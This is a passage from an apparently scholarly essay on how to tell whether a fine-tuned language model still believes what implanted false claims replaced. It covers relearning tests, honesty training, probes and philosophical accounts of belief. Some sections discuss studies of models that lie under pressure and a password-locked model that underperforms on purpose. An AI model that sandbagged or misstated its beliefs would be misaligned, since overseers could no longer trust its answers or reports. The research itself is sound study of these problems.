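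Retraining on T helps recover V because the same unlearning hid both. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not recover V. This is a particular worry with implanted claims because researchers often implant only one per model, and a model fine-tuned only on cake temperatures has no other hidden facts to retrain on.

Later work has adopted the design but often scores it differently. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) both subtract accuracy before retraining from accuracy after it. If unlearning lowers accuracy from 80% to 76% and retraining restores it to 80%, the difference is only four points because the model lost little. Deeb and Roger's ratio would be about 100%. Evidence of suppression requires both scores, because a claim's return is informative only if the claim first disappeared.

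### Savings and the right baseline

When there is no suitable set T, one can retrain on the original claim itself and compare the model with one that never knew it:

savings = 1 − (steps the fine-tuned model needs to relearn the claim) / (steps a model that never knew it needs)

The term comes from the psychology of memory, where people often relearn a forgotten list faster than they learned it the first time.

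Here is an example with invented numbers. Training continues until the model gives "350" a probability of at least 0.9. A model that never knew the right temperature takes 50 steps, and the fine-tuned model takes 10, so the savings are 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. The savings would be 0 if the fine-tuned model took 50 steps and −0.5 if it took 75.

A negative result wouldn't necessarily mean the original claim was gone. The fine-tuned model starts with a strong tendency to answer 450 °F, which training has to remove, while the other model starts with no such tendency. A fairer comparison is with a model that never learned the right temperature but had 450 °F implanted in the same way. If that model takes 100 steps, the fine-tuned model's 75 steps represent savings of 0.25 instead of −0.5.

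Researchers are unlikely to pretrain a large model without cake recipes just to get a baseline. But some of the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted concern events after the model's training cutoff, so the model never learned what really happened. Researchers could get a baseline by training the model on the truth about those events and counting the steps it takes to learn it. They would have to compare claims of similar plausibility, because a model learns an unsurprising fact quickly whether or not it once knew it.

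Savings aren't much use when a model is trained on T and tested on V. A model that never knew the facts in V shouldn't reach the threshold however long it trains on T, so even a very slow recovery would give savings of nearly 1. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training is more informative in this case.

#### One step, two steps, three steps

Rupa and Andy show that the number of training steps needed to recover a string can be very misleading without the right comparison. They trained a network with about 800,000 parameters to recite an inserted string, edited various parts of the network to suppress it, and then trained on the string again. The edited models recited the string after one to three steps, which looks like strong evidence that it had never been removed.

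But the unedited model took two steps by the same measure, even though it could recite the string before the test began, so the counts can hardly be measuring how much the models had to learn. Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one step was not removed. That conclusion needs a step count for a model that had never seen the string, which their comparison doesn't include. If such a model also took three steps, the quick return would be very weak evidence that the secret was still there.

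A different test did include an untrained model, and it used ordinary background text without the string. After fifty steps, the edited model still gave the string a probability below 0.0026, and the untrained one stayed below 0.016. So one recovery test restored the string almost at once, while the other didn't restore it at all. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the background text had never been hidden, so training on it didn't require the network to undo the edit.

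#### Comparison with a model retrained from scratch

Small image generators are practical to retrain on only the images to be kept, which provides the proper baseline for relearning speed. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made models forget a category of image, such as a handwritten digit or male faces, and compared how fast they relearned it with how fast a retrained model learned it. The model that had unlearned a digit was slower than the retrained one, but the model that had unlearned faces from a set of celebrity photographs was faster. Mandal and Gottwald infer that their method removed the digit but left the faces encoded.

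The inference about the faces is stronger because information left in the weights would naturally explain why a model relearns faster than one that never had it. Slower relearning could mean that the information is gone, but unlearning could also have left some resistance to relearning the digit, much as training on 450 °F leaves resistance to 350 °F.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares networks trained to match the outputs of an "oracle" that lacked the unwanted knowledge. An existing model trained this way remained vulnerable to relearning, but a randomly initialised network was much more resistant. Recovery tests can therefore detect a model's history where its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal it. Someone who thinks behaviour decides what a model believes will reply that its history doesn't matter to what it believes now, because that history doesn't show in its behaviour.

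### The form of the retraining text

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark that seemed to support researchers' assumption that retraining recovers forgotten material best when it covers a related topic. The sets of retraining text differed in size, so some models had received more training steps than others. Once they equalised the steps and took the best score from each run, the advantage of related text mostly disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

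A model can't learn anything about Hogwarts from filler text, so this is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. It also suggests that the unlearning was so fragile that almost any further training could disturb it.

Yoon and colleagues then tested form and topic directly. They began with a Llama 2 7B model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, and made it forget ten of those authors. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set contained other kinds of questions about the same authors, and the other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors.

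Under all three unlearning methods, training on full-name questions about other people restored the forgotten authors' names much more effectively than training on questions about the forgotten authors themselves. In one case, the questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing after many steps, whereas the full-name questions needed only a few. This is surprising because the questions about the forgotten authors contained the missing names. One asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and gave the answer, Kuwait City. Yet training on a full-name question about an author born in Taipei did more to help the model name the author born in Kuwait City.

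The full names of other authors give no clue to the missing ones, so the model must have retained the names it recovered. But a test with only the same-author questions would have suggested that the names were gone. A negative result may mean only that the researchers retrained on text of the wrong form. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds a similar dependence on format and argues that a reliable test may require knowing the unlearning method. It also warns that retraining can inject the information it is supposed to recover.

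Savings have the same problem. If a claim returns after 10 steps of retraining on one form of text and 40 on another, the measurement partly reflects how well the text matches the earlier fine-tuning. For the cake claim, suitable retraining questions might ask what temperature is right for storing bananas or keeping a tropical fish tank. These have the same form as the trained questions but don't reveal how hot the oven should be.

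Yoon and colleagues also found that rewriting the unwanted material in varied forms before unlearning made it harder to recover. Synthetic document finetuning already uses varied text, so claims implanted this way might be harder to reverse than claims trained as questions and answers. If so, it would be unclear whether the variety had erased more of the original claim or had only reduced the number of ways to uncover it.

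### Honesty training

Retraining on other facts encourages a model to recall things. Training that encourages it to say what it takes to be true would be more relevant to what it believes. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried this on Claude models in five situations where the models gave false answers or concealed something. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false.

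Wang and colleagues' most effective training taught the models to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when they added prompts asking for honesty. The training material was unrelated to the tests, so they argue that the models can't have learned the true answers from it. They treat the improvement as some evidence that the models had been lying.

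The average needs careful interpretation because, for one of the five situations, the researchers kept only questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the user's purpose seemed harmless and incorrectly when it seemed harmful. Honesty in that situation therefore started at 0%, and any disturbance to the model could only raise it.

In another situation, closer to an implanted claim, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems as well as a stronger model when the prompt contained a password, and only as well as a weaker one otherwise. Honesty training improved its answers to prompts without the password. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the earlier wrong answers were lies. The model might have believed them, or it might have had different beliefs in different contexts, none of which was its belief in general.

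Wang and colleagues have some evidence against these possibilities. When they showed the model its solutions, still without the password, and asked whether they contained falsehoods, it distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87. When they had it write the user's next message, it said the solution was wrong for 77% of the wrong solutions, but also for about 40% of the correct ones. They call their evidence significant but not definitive, which seems fair.

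In the cake example, researchers could test this by training the model on honesty in unrelated conversations and then asking it for the temperature. A return to 350 °F would be consistent with suppression of the original belief, but honesty training might also undo fine-tuning in general. To check, researchers could use the same fine-tuning method to implant true claims that the model didn't previously know. If honesty training makes the model abandon those too, its return to 350 °F is weak evidence about what it had believed.

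It would also help to start with models whose hidden knowledge is less in doubt. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) use Qwen3 models, which often state falsehoods about subjects that their developers trained them to censor, such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge before anyone tries to restore it. Models that researchers trained to lie are often less suitable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many such models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a model has come to believe its false answers, honesty training shouldn't change those answers.

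### Remembering a view one has given up

The main objection to letting recoverability decide is that people remember things they no longer believe. An astronomer who grew up counting Pluto as the ninth planet and changed her mind in 2006 can still recite the old list, and a few evenings with old textbooks might have her saying "nine planets" again. This shows that she remembers her former view, but not that she believed it all along.

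By Deeb and Roger's definition, she has not lost the information, since her brain would presumably be different if she had learned a different list as a child. The definition correctly treats her as someone who still knows what the old view was, but it doesn't distinguish her from someone who secretly holds it.

Such information remains useful to a language model even if its beliefs change. A model that came to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F would still need the 350 °F figure to predict the text of most cookbooks, and losing the figure entirely would make it worse at describing what other people think.

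Retraining can also change what a model believes. Suppose researchers implant 40 false claims about kitchens, then retrain the model on the truth about 30 of them. If the model sincerely believed all 40, it now has evidence that much of what it recently learned was false, and it could reasonably go back to what it remembers about the other ten. In that case, the test itself caused the original beliefs to return. Keeping the facts independent prevents the model from inferring the truth about the ten from the other 30, but it doesn't prevent the model from concluding that the ten implanted claims are unreliable.

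#### Speed and selectivity

Defenders of the recoverability view can reply that it matters how the original claim returns. If the claim was only suppressed, further training just has to remove an obstacle, which should be quicker than changing what the model believes. If ten steps of training on fruit storage bring back 350 °F in answers, recipes and oven code, it's hard to see how that training could have changed the model's belief. Recovery should also be selective, so the model should return to 350 °F rather than another temperature, and it should keep any true claims that researchers implanted in the same way.

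Selectivity helps rule out general damage to the fine-tuning, but it doesn't distinguish a belief from a memory, because memories are just as selective. The astronomer, for example, returns to nine planets and not to eleven. Speed is also ambiguous, because a model might need very little training to start repeating something it remembers well.

A better comparison would use claims that the model has memorized but treats as false. Most models have learned that people once counted Pluto as the ninth planet and that doctors once blamed malaria on bad air. Researchers could compare how readily retraining makes a model assert these old claims as true with how readily it brings back 350 °F. The retraining facts would have to relate to the target claim in the same way in each case, so for Pluto they might be other outdated claims, restated as true. If 350 °F came back much faster, and the model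 also began to use it in inferences and actions, memory alone would be a less convincing explanation.

Without that comparison, recovery tests are better at ruling out suppression than at establishing it. If a model has kept no trace of 350 °F, it can't be holding back a belief in it. A failed recovery can be evidence that no trace remains, provided the retraining text has the right form and the same procedure works on a model known to be hiding the fact. A successful recovery shows that the information survived, but not whether the model believed it.

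### Testing the same implanted claim in all three ways

No published study appears to have applied behavioural tests, probes and retraining to the same implanted claim. Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger include retraining in their measures of belief depth.

Some work on unlearning comes close to this view. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examined outputs, activations and relearning in models that had unlearned a collection of news articles. Asked when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, an unlearned model answered 2004, but a decoder trained on activations from one of its later layers produced the correct answer, 2005. After 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forgotten material, models unlearned by existing methods recovered much of what they had seemed to lose. The retraining may have retaught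 some of this, because its examples came from the same material used to score the models.

However, nobody trained the model to believe the date was 2004. Unlearning made the right answer less likely, and the model produced 2004 instead. The experiment shows that the activations still carried the correct date, but there was no implanted claim that the model might have accepted. Rupa and Andy's experiments also combine behaviour, a probe and relearning, but they concern a memorised string, which a network can recite without believing anything.

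An experiment on implanted claims could reuse most of the existing methods. Researchers would implant falsehoods on many independent subjects, run the behavioural tests and probes, and then retrain copies of the model on the truth about some of the subjects. They would need several comparisons to interpret any recovery:

| Comparison | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| The same retraining on a model that never knew the original claims but has the same falsehoods implanted | The retraining taught the answers |
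| The same amount of training on neutral text | Any further training would have undone the fine-tuning |
| True claims implanted by the same method | The retraining removed everything recently learned |
| A model known to be hiding the original claims | The test was too weak to recover them |
| Claims that the model remembers but rejects | The model remembered the original claims without believing them |

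Researchers should run the behavioural tests both before and after retraining. If, before retraining, the model's inferences and actions already relied on 350 °F while its answers gave 450 °F, a quick return to 350 °F in its answers would fit a belief that training had kept it from stating. If its inferences and actions had also relied on 450 °F, the quick return could just as well be a memory of what it used to think.

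## Rules that combine several kinds of evidence

Researchers who run behavioural tests, probes and retraining on the same model still need a way to combine the results before they can settle what it believes. A priority rule avoids this need by treating one kind of evidence as decisive. Other researchers combine their evidence: some ascribe a belief only when several conditions hold together, some when any one condition holds, and some decline to ascribe a belief when the results are inconsistent. The choice of rule makes no difference when all the evidence agrees, but it leads to very different conclusions about the model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity.

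### Requiring every condition

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. They look inside the model because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. A person can show which of two claims she thinks more likely by choosing which one to bet a dollar on. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and change everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein's pessimism about bets now looks somewhat overstated, since the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested took hypothetical bets that fitted their stated probabilities.

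Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language similarly assumes that he is right about whether it is raining, but assumes nothing about his views on monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. They considered requiring only that its beliefs be reasonable given its training data, since whoever controls the data could trick a model into terrible beliefs. They rejected this mainly because reasonableness is much harder to test, though they allow that it may suit models trained on curated or synthetic text. A model trained on 40,000 documents in which cakes bake at 450 °F is a similar case, because its belief about the temperature could be both reasonable and false.

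Coherence requires the readings to be roughly consistent, to hold when statements are reworded, and to extend to combinations of statements. If a probe works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also work on the two joined by "and", in either order. Researchers can check coherence without knowing whether the statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

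Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. If the model represented truth in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, a probe trained on cities would misclassify statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this condition pragmatic. A model could track truth in a more piecemeal way, but researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs.

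The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it works out what to write. Suppose you ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it picks the umbrella. You then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and ask again. If it now picks the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Most cases are harder because how a model uses a belief also depends on its goals. A model that aims to deceive benefits from true beliefs as much as one that aims to inform, but it will write different things.

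Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of these conditions is enough alone. The early probes chosen only for accuracy failed on negated sentences, and the unsupervised search that relied mainly on coherence could pick out popular opinion instead of truth. They treat all four conditions as matters of degree, so a representation is more belief-like the better it meets them. They hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while the weights change, so recovery evidence has no part in their standard.

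In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against the four conditions. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports use. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by probing across datasets, was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads.

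The moderate result for coherence matters most for implanted claims, because a model that accepts a claim in one setting and rejects it in another is incoherent about that claim. If models are only moderately coherent in general, some of the inconsistency about gravity may have nothing to do with fine-tuning. The result for uniformity also depends on how researchers train the probe, so a failure could come from the probe rather than the model.

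These conditions apply to how a model represents truth in general. A truth direction could meet all of them on thousands of ordinary facts without showing which law of gravity the model believes. To judge whether a model believes a particular claim, one might require it to assert the claim, reason from it, maintain it under challenge and represent it as true. Accuracy can't be one of these conditions, since the implanted claim is usually false by design. The belief-depth framework provides a similar list, but it measures how deep a belief is without setting a threshold for what counts as belief.

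### Accepting any one condition

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, wanted to train probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements that the model believes to be false. To label their examples, they needed a definition of belief that they could apply without a long investigation of each model. They count a model as believing a statement s in a context C if at least one of these is true:

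- C contains clear evidence for s, such as the output of a software tool that states it.
- C contains some pressure to deny s, but the model affirms s with high probability once the smallest possible edit removes the pressure.
- The model is known to achieve low loss on a training corpus, and it could not do so without internalising s. The corpus may be pretraining text or text that researchers used to implant a belief.

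Suppose an oven manufacturer's system prompt tells a model to promote the hottest setting, and the model recommends 450 °F for a cake. If it recommends 350 °F without that instruction, then by the neutral elicitation test it believed 350 °F was right all along, and its recommendation of 450 °F was knowingly false.

Neutral elicitation works here because the pressure is in the prompt. Assertion-level fine-tuning changes the weights, which no edit to the prompt can undo, so even a neutral question about cakes would get the trained answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues require that no competing incentive remain after the edit, and they give a belief instilled by training as an example of such an incentive. They evidently saw that these two conditions could conflict.

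The condition about training has a different problem. Loss is easy to measure, but it is hard to show that a model had to internalise a claim to reach that loss. Even if the documents are varied, a model might predict them well by learning how such documents usually continue. Tests of belief depth are meant to show whether training did more than this, so one can't assume that it did when interpreting their results.

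None of this is a serious fault in a definition for labelling training data, because Hollinsworth and colleagues could choose examples with clear evidence and leave out the rest. Someone who wants to know what one particular fine-tuned model believes can't leave out the case when its evidence is unclear.

### Withholding a verdict

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether models lie when they have a reason to. Each example has a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. To find the model's belief, the researchers ask about the proposition three times without that pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model converts each response into a value for the proposition and treats noncommittal answers, such as "some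 people say", as giving no value. If the responses are inconsistent or show a lack of knowledge, the researchers record "no belief".

They skip these questions when the prompt supplies the facts, and assume that the model believes what it has just been told. Hollinsworth and colleagues make the same assumption about evidence in the context.

In the main score, a model cannot lie about a proposition it has no belief about, but the example still counts in the total, which can make a weak model look honest. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of examples, while Llama 3.3 70B lied in 44.9%. But the smaller model was explicitly honest in only 13.9%, compared with 24.7% for the larger one. In the other 73%, the smaller model was evasive, refused or had no consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples without a belief, models trained with more computing power still tended to lie more,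 but the correlation was weaker.

Of these two ways of scoring, only the one that removes examples with conflicting answers abstains from judging them. Recording "no belief" is a verdict, and it amounts to an all-conditions rule because the model counts as believing something only if every answer agrees.

### The gravity case

The fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. If each of these tests is one condition, the rules give these verdicts:

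| Results | Every condition required | Any condition enough | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests favour the inverse-cube law | Believes the inverse-cube law | Believes the inverse-cube law | Believes the inverse-cube law |
| Both tests favour the inverse-square law | Believes the inverse-square law | Believes the inverse-square law | Believes the inverse-square law |
| One test favours each law | Believes neither | Believes both | No verdict |

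Under a strict rule that a belief must meet every condition, the inverse-cube law fails because of the critique, and the inverse-square law fails because of the physics problems. One failure is enough, so a probe could not change either verdict. The rule therefore treats this model like one that was never trained on text about gravity, even though the fine-tuned model produces many statements about both laws. Treating the conditions as matters of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, avoids this result, but someone then has to decide how much success in solving problems makes up for failure in the critique.

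Under an any-condition rule, the model believes two incompatible laws. This isn't absurd in itself, since people sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing, but it is a problem for detecting lies. Stating the inverse-cube law would contradict the model's belief in the inverse-square law, and vice versa, so any definite answer about the exponent would count as a knowing falsehood.

Hollinsworth and colleagues can avoid some of this because they define belief relative to a context. Perhaps the model believes the inverse-cube law while it solves problems and the inverse-square law while it looks for errors. But their condition about training does not depend on the conversation. If the model still predicts ordinary physics textbooks well, as well as the synthetic documents, it could count as believing both laws in every context.

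Whether an abstaining rule abstains on the gravity model depends on which questions it includes. The questions in MASK might not reveal any conflict. If asked three times about the law of gravity and then about related details, the model would probably give answers that all fit the inverse-cube law, and the procedure would record a settled belief. The rule would abstain only if the questions included something like the critique. It would then also exclude most other cases in which suppression is a serious possibility, because suppression that the tests can detect will usually appear as an inconsistency. A study that reported only the remaining cases would make implanted claims look more settled than they are.

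The verdicts also depend on how many tests researchers run. Suppose they run ten independent tests, each of which gives the right result 90% of the time. A model that believes a claim will pass all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A model that does not believe it will pass at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Adding tests therefore makes the strict rule miss more real beliefs and the permissive rule ascribe more beliefs that the model does not hold, when more testing should make a verdict more reliable.

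Developers could choose between these errors according to how much harm each would do. If they had tried to replace dangerous knowledge with a falsehood, they might treat the original belief as surviving if any test found it, and treat the implanted one as established only if every test agreed. In the gravity example, they would assume that the model still believed the inverse-square law. That may be sensible caution, but it is based on the harm a mistake would do, not on evidence of what the model believes.

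### Why agreement counts

A convergence standard, which ascribes belief only when several kinds of evidence agree, has good precedents in science. Physicists estimated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, from Brownian motion, radioactive decay, X-ray diffraction and electrochemistry. The estimates agreed, which would have been an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, calls a hypothesis robust when several techniques with independent background assumptions support it.

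Whether the techniques' errors are independent matters more than how many techniques are used. Suppose a model does not believe an implanted claim, but a probe and a behavioural test each have a 20% chance of wrongly indicating that it does. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 4% of cases. If the same thing causes both errors, both will be wrong in 20% of cases, and the second result adds no information to the first.

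Stegenga describes a case in which agreement between methods seems to have misled biologists. Several ways of preparing bacteria for the electron microscope produced the same apparent structure, which is now generally considered an artefact, although philosophers disagree about what to conclude from the episode. Evidence about a fine-tuned model could mislead in a similar way if the familiarity of an implanted claim both pushed a probe's reading towards "true" and made the model quick to use the claim.

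Some agreement between results comes from measuring them in the same way. The robustness tests by Slocum and colleagues put the model under different kinds of pressure but keep the same questions about the claim and the same method of judging the answers, so a mistake by the judge could affect every test. Asking a question three times, as Ren and colleagues do, guards against random variation in the answers but not against the effects of fine-tuning, which would change all three.

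Very different methods aren't necessarily independent either. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish methods that depend on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods that are probabilistically independent. They argue that the first kind of difference isn't enough to justify an argument from agreement. A linear probe and a four-turn debate are almost entirely different procedures, but familiarity could still bias the results of both.

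A new test is more useful if it could rule out an explanation that the earlier tests could not. If a model has already answered 450 °F in English, Spanish and Russian, asking the same question in Korean adds little. Asking it to write code for an oven adds more, because it helps to rule out the possibility that training changed only its answers to questions.

### When the evidence does not converge

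Stegenga accepts that agreement between independent methods is valuable, but he argues that scientists rarely have it. When results conflict, he considers robustness "worse than useless", because having several kinds of evidence is what created the problem. He separates two kinds of conflict. Results are inconsistent if one supports a hypothesis and another supports its denial, as in the gravity case. They are incongruent if they are so different in kind that comparing them requires further assumptions. The results for the character-trained version of Qwen 3 8B are incongruent because nobody knows what defence rate to expect from such a small shift in its probe readings.

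Stegenga's main example is a dispute about how influenza spreads. Clinicians thought it spread by close contact, because outbreaks did not show the scattered pattern of airborne diseases and hospital staff rarely caught it unless they provided close care. Some virologists thought it could be airborne, citing mathematical models and a case in which one passenger infected many others on a grounded aeroplane. Health departments still had to choose masks for their staff. British guidance appealed to the "balance of evidence", but he objects that its authors had no principled method for balancing such different results.

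Supporters of a convergence standard might reply that it does give an answer when evidence conflicts, namely that we should not ascribe the belief. But Stegenga points out that agreement is sufficient for confidence in a hypothesis, not necessary. A hypothesis can be true even when some of the evidence points the other way. So the conflicting evidence in the gravity case shows that nobody has established which law the model believes, but not that it believes neither. This is a serious objection to the strict all-conditions rule if "believes neither" means more than "not established".

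A priority rule would remove the conflict by treating some evidence as less relevant, ranking either behaviour above probes or probes above behaviour. As Stegenga says of such choices in general, this only moves the difficulty, because the ranking then needs a reason.

The best reply is that convergence is more useful as a goal than as a formula for adding up results. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022), a response to Stegenga that draws on clinical research, defends robustness as an aim of scientific inquiry. When methods conflict, at least one of them is responding to something researchers have not accounted for, and they can try to find out what.

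Slocum and colleagues removed part of the conflict between probe readings and behaviour in prompted models by taking both measurements under the same instruction to scrutinise.

The same approach might work for the gravity case. The critique differs from a physics problem in that it sets a different task, shows the model a statement of the law, and warns that something is wrong. Researchers could change these one at a time. They could warn the model that it may have learned a false law and then give it an ordinary problem, or show it the text and ask for a summary followed by a calculation. If the warning alone made the model switch to the inverse-square law when solving problems, the two tests would agree once their conditions matched. If the model switched only when asked to criticise, the warning would not explain the conflict, and researchers could examine the task next. Probe readings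 at each step would show whether the representation of the law changed along with the behaviour.

This reply doesn't fully answer Stegenga, because it recommends another experiment but leaves open what to believe in the meantime. It also assumes that better-matched tests would remove the cause of the conflict. If researchers matched everything else and the model still used one law for problems and the other for criticism, further tests might only describe the split more precisely.

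## The view that disagreement shows in-between belief

Schwitzgebel thinks some subjects neither quite believe a claim nor quite fail to believe it. If the gravity model's split remains after every attempt to match the tests, then on his account there may be no belief in one law or the other behind it, and an accurate description of the model has to describe the split. Someone who thinks the model must believe one of the laws will instead keep looking for that belief.

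### Belief as fit to a stereotype

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) starts from what he calls a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with a trait or state. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person includes getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly. Being hot-tempered is just a matter of matching this stereotype well enough, and he thinks belief works the same way.

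His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Its stereotype includes behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when you want a beer, and cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. It also includes phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say she has the belief.

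A host who denies having any beer because he is stingy still believes there is beer in his fridge. Schwitzgebel has no exact rule for when to excuse such deviations from how a believer would normally act, but he considers how far they are likely to spread to other behavior. Once the guest leaves, the host will go back to acting as if there is beer in the fridge. Someone who denies having beer without such a motive will probably also fail to look there when he is thirsty.

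Some people are between clearly believing something and clearly not believing it. Ellen, for example, studied Spanish at school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. You can say she believes the rule if you want to predict which side she would take in a debate about it, but not if you want to predict whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the most useful description of it is different.

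### Four ways to classify Juliet

Schwitzgebel describes a harder case in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but her unguarded reactions are biased. On the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An excellent essay surprises her more if a black student wrote it, and she needs more evidence to recognise that a job applicant is clever if the applicant is black. She may know this about herself and try to correct it.

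Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes what she avows. In their view, belief governs our thoughtful responses and changes with the evidence, while something else, which Gendler calls "alief", governs our habits and automatic reactions. Schwitzgebel replies that they exaggerate the contrast. Habits can respond to evidence, since someone who starts parking in a new place may soon walk there without thinking. Avowals often fail to respond to evidence, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to change their stated views on race if good evidence went against them. Treating the avowal as the belief also ignores most of what Juliet's students would want to know about her.

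David Hunter's view instead implies that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but is alienated from this belief, as a smoker can be alienated from the desire for a cigarette. Schwitzgebel says he would lean this way if he had to choose. But this answer leaves out how Juliet reasons when she reflects and which side she takes in an argument. Repudiating a belief also partly undermines it, because someone who sincerely argues against a claim is not treating it as true, at least in that respect.

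Darrell Rowbottom would say that Juliet's belief shifts, and that she believes in equality during a debate but loses confidence in it when she looks at her class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither, since people don't lose their beliefs when they turn to something else. She can also show both attitudes at once, for instance by undervaluing a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

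The remaining option, which Schwitzgebel attributes to Brie Gertler, is that Juliet believes both the egalitarian claim and its negation. He thinks this makes sense only if one specifies the respects in which she is egalitarian and the respects in which she isn't. After that, he sees nothing useful in adding that she believes both. He also holds that nobody can fit both stereotypes well at the same time, but he admits that this argument risks assuming what he wants to show.

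His own answer is that Juliet is an in-between case, like a computer that is stable except just after printing.

The objection to shifting beliefs is weaker for a language model, which does nothing between conversations and so has no equivalent of mowing the lawn. We could describe only what it believes in each kind of conversation, but developers deciding whether to release a model need a description of the weights, which are the same in every conversation. A list of what the model believes in each specified context would be close to the description Schwitzgebel recommends anyway.

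### From people to fine-tuned models

Schwitzgebel points out that a system without conscious experience could be a paradigm case of a believer* but only an in-between believer, because "belief*" leaves out conscious experience. The lack of experience would affect the system's belief about the capital of France as much as its belief in an implanted claim, so it would not be evidence about the effects of fine-tuning. For models, the interesting in-between beliefs are therefore those that only partly fit the behavioural and cognitive parts of the stereotype.

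Schwitzgebel introduced belief* for ordinary language models and robots. Extending it to models with implanted claims requires further steps that he did not take. One is deciding what the stereotype contains, since most people have no settled expectations about how a text-only system would act if it believed that cakes bake at 450 °F. Schwitzgebel allows in a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), that scientists might construct a stereotype instead of taking it from everyday psychology. The tests of belief depth could provide one.

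We also have to decide which deviations to excuse. Schwitzgebel stipulates that Juliet is sincere. If she defended equality only to keep her job, we would excuse her arguments and say that she believes the races are unequal. We cannot stipulate that a fine-tuned model is sincere, because whether it is sincere is part of what we are trying to find out.

A deviation that affects only a narrow range of responses need not show in-between belief. Schwitzgebel accepts that a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes it will hold him, because his fear affects only a few of his responses. If a model gives 450 °F only in direct answers and relies on 350 °F in everything else, it is better described as believing 350 °F, with training suppressing that answer. In-between belief is plausible only if the model also uses 450 °F in some of its inferences and actions, and 350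 °F in others.

Researchers also need a baseline from facts that fine-tuning did not change. Belief stereotypes are useful because most people mostly fit them, and Schwitzgebel concedes that they would serve little purpose if cases like Ellen's were the norm. Such cases may be closer to the norm for models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of humans or animals.

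### Four explanations of mixed results

In-between belief is easy to confuse with three other things. The table uses the gravity model to show what would distinguish them.

| Explanation | What it means | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| In-between belief | The model has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the inverse-cube law and lacks others | The mixture persists in well-matched tests, including tests within a single kind of task |
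| Middling confidence | The model gives the law a probability of around 50% | It hedges and accepts the same odds in every task |
| Investigator's uncertainty | The model has a settled belief, but the tests have not yet shown which | Further tests increasingly favour one law |
| Two full beliefs in different contexts | The model fully believes one law when solving problems and the other when criticising | Within each context, all the tests agree |

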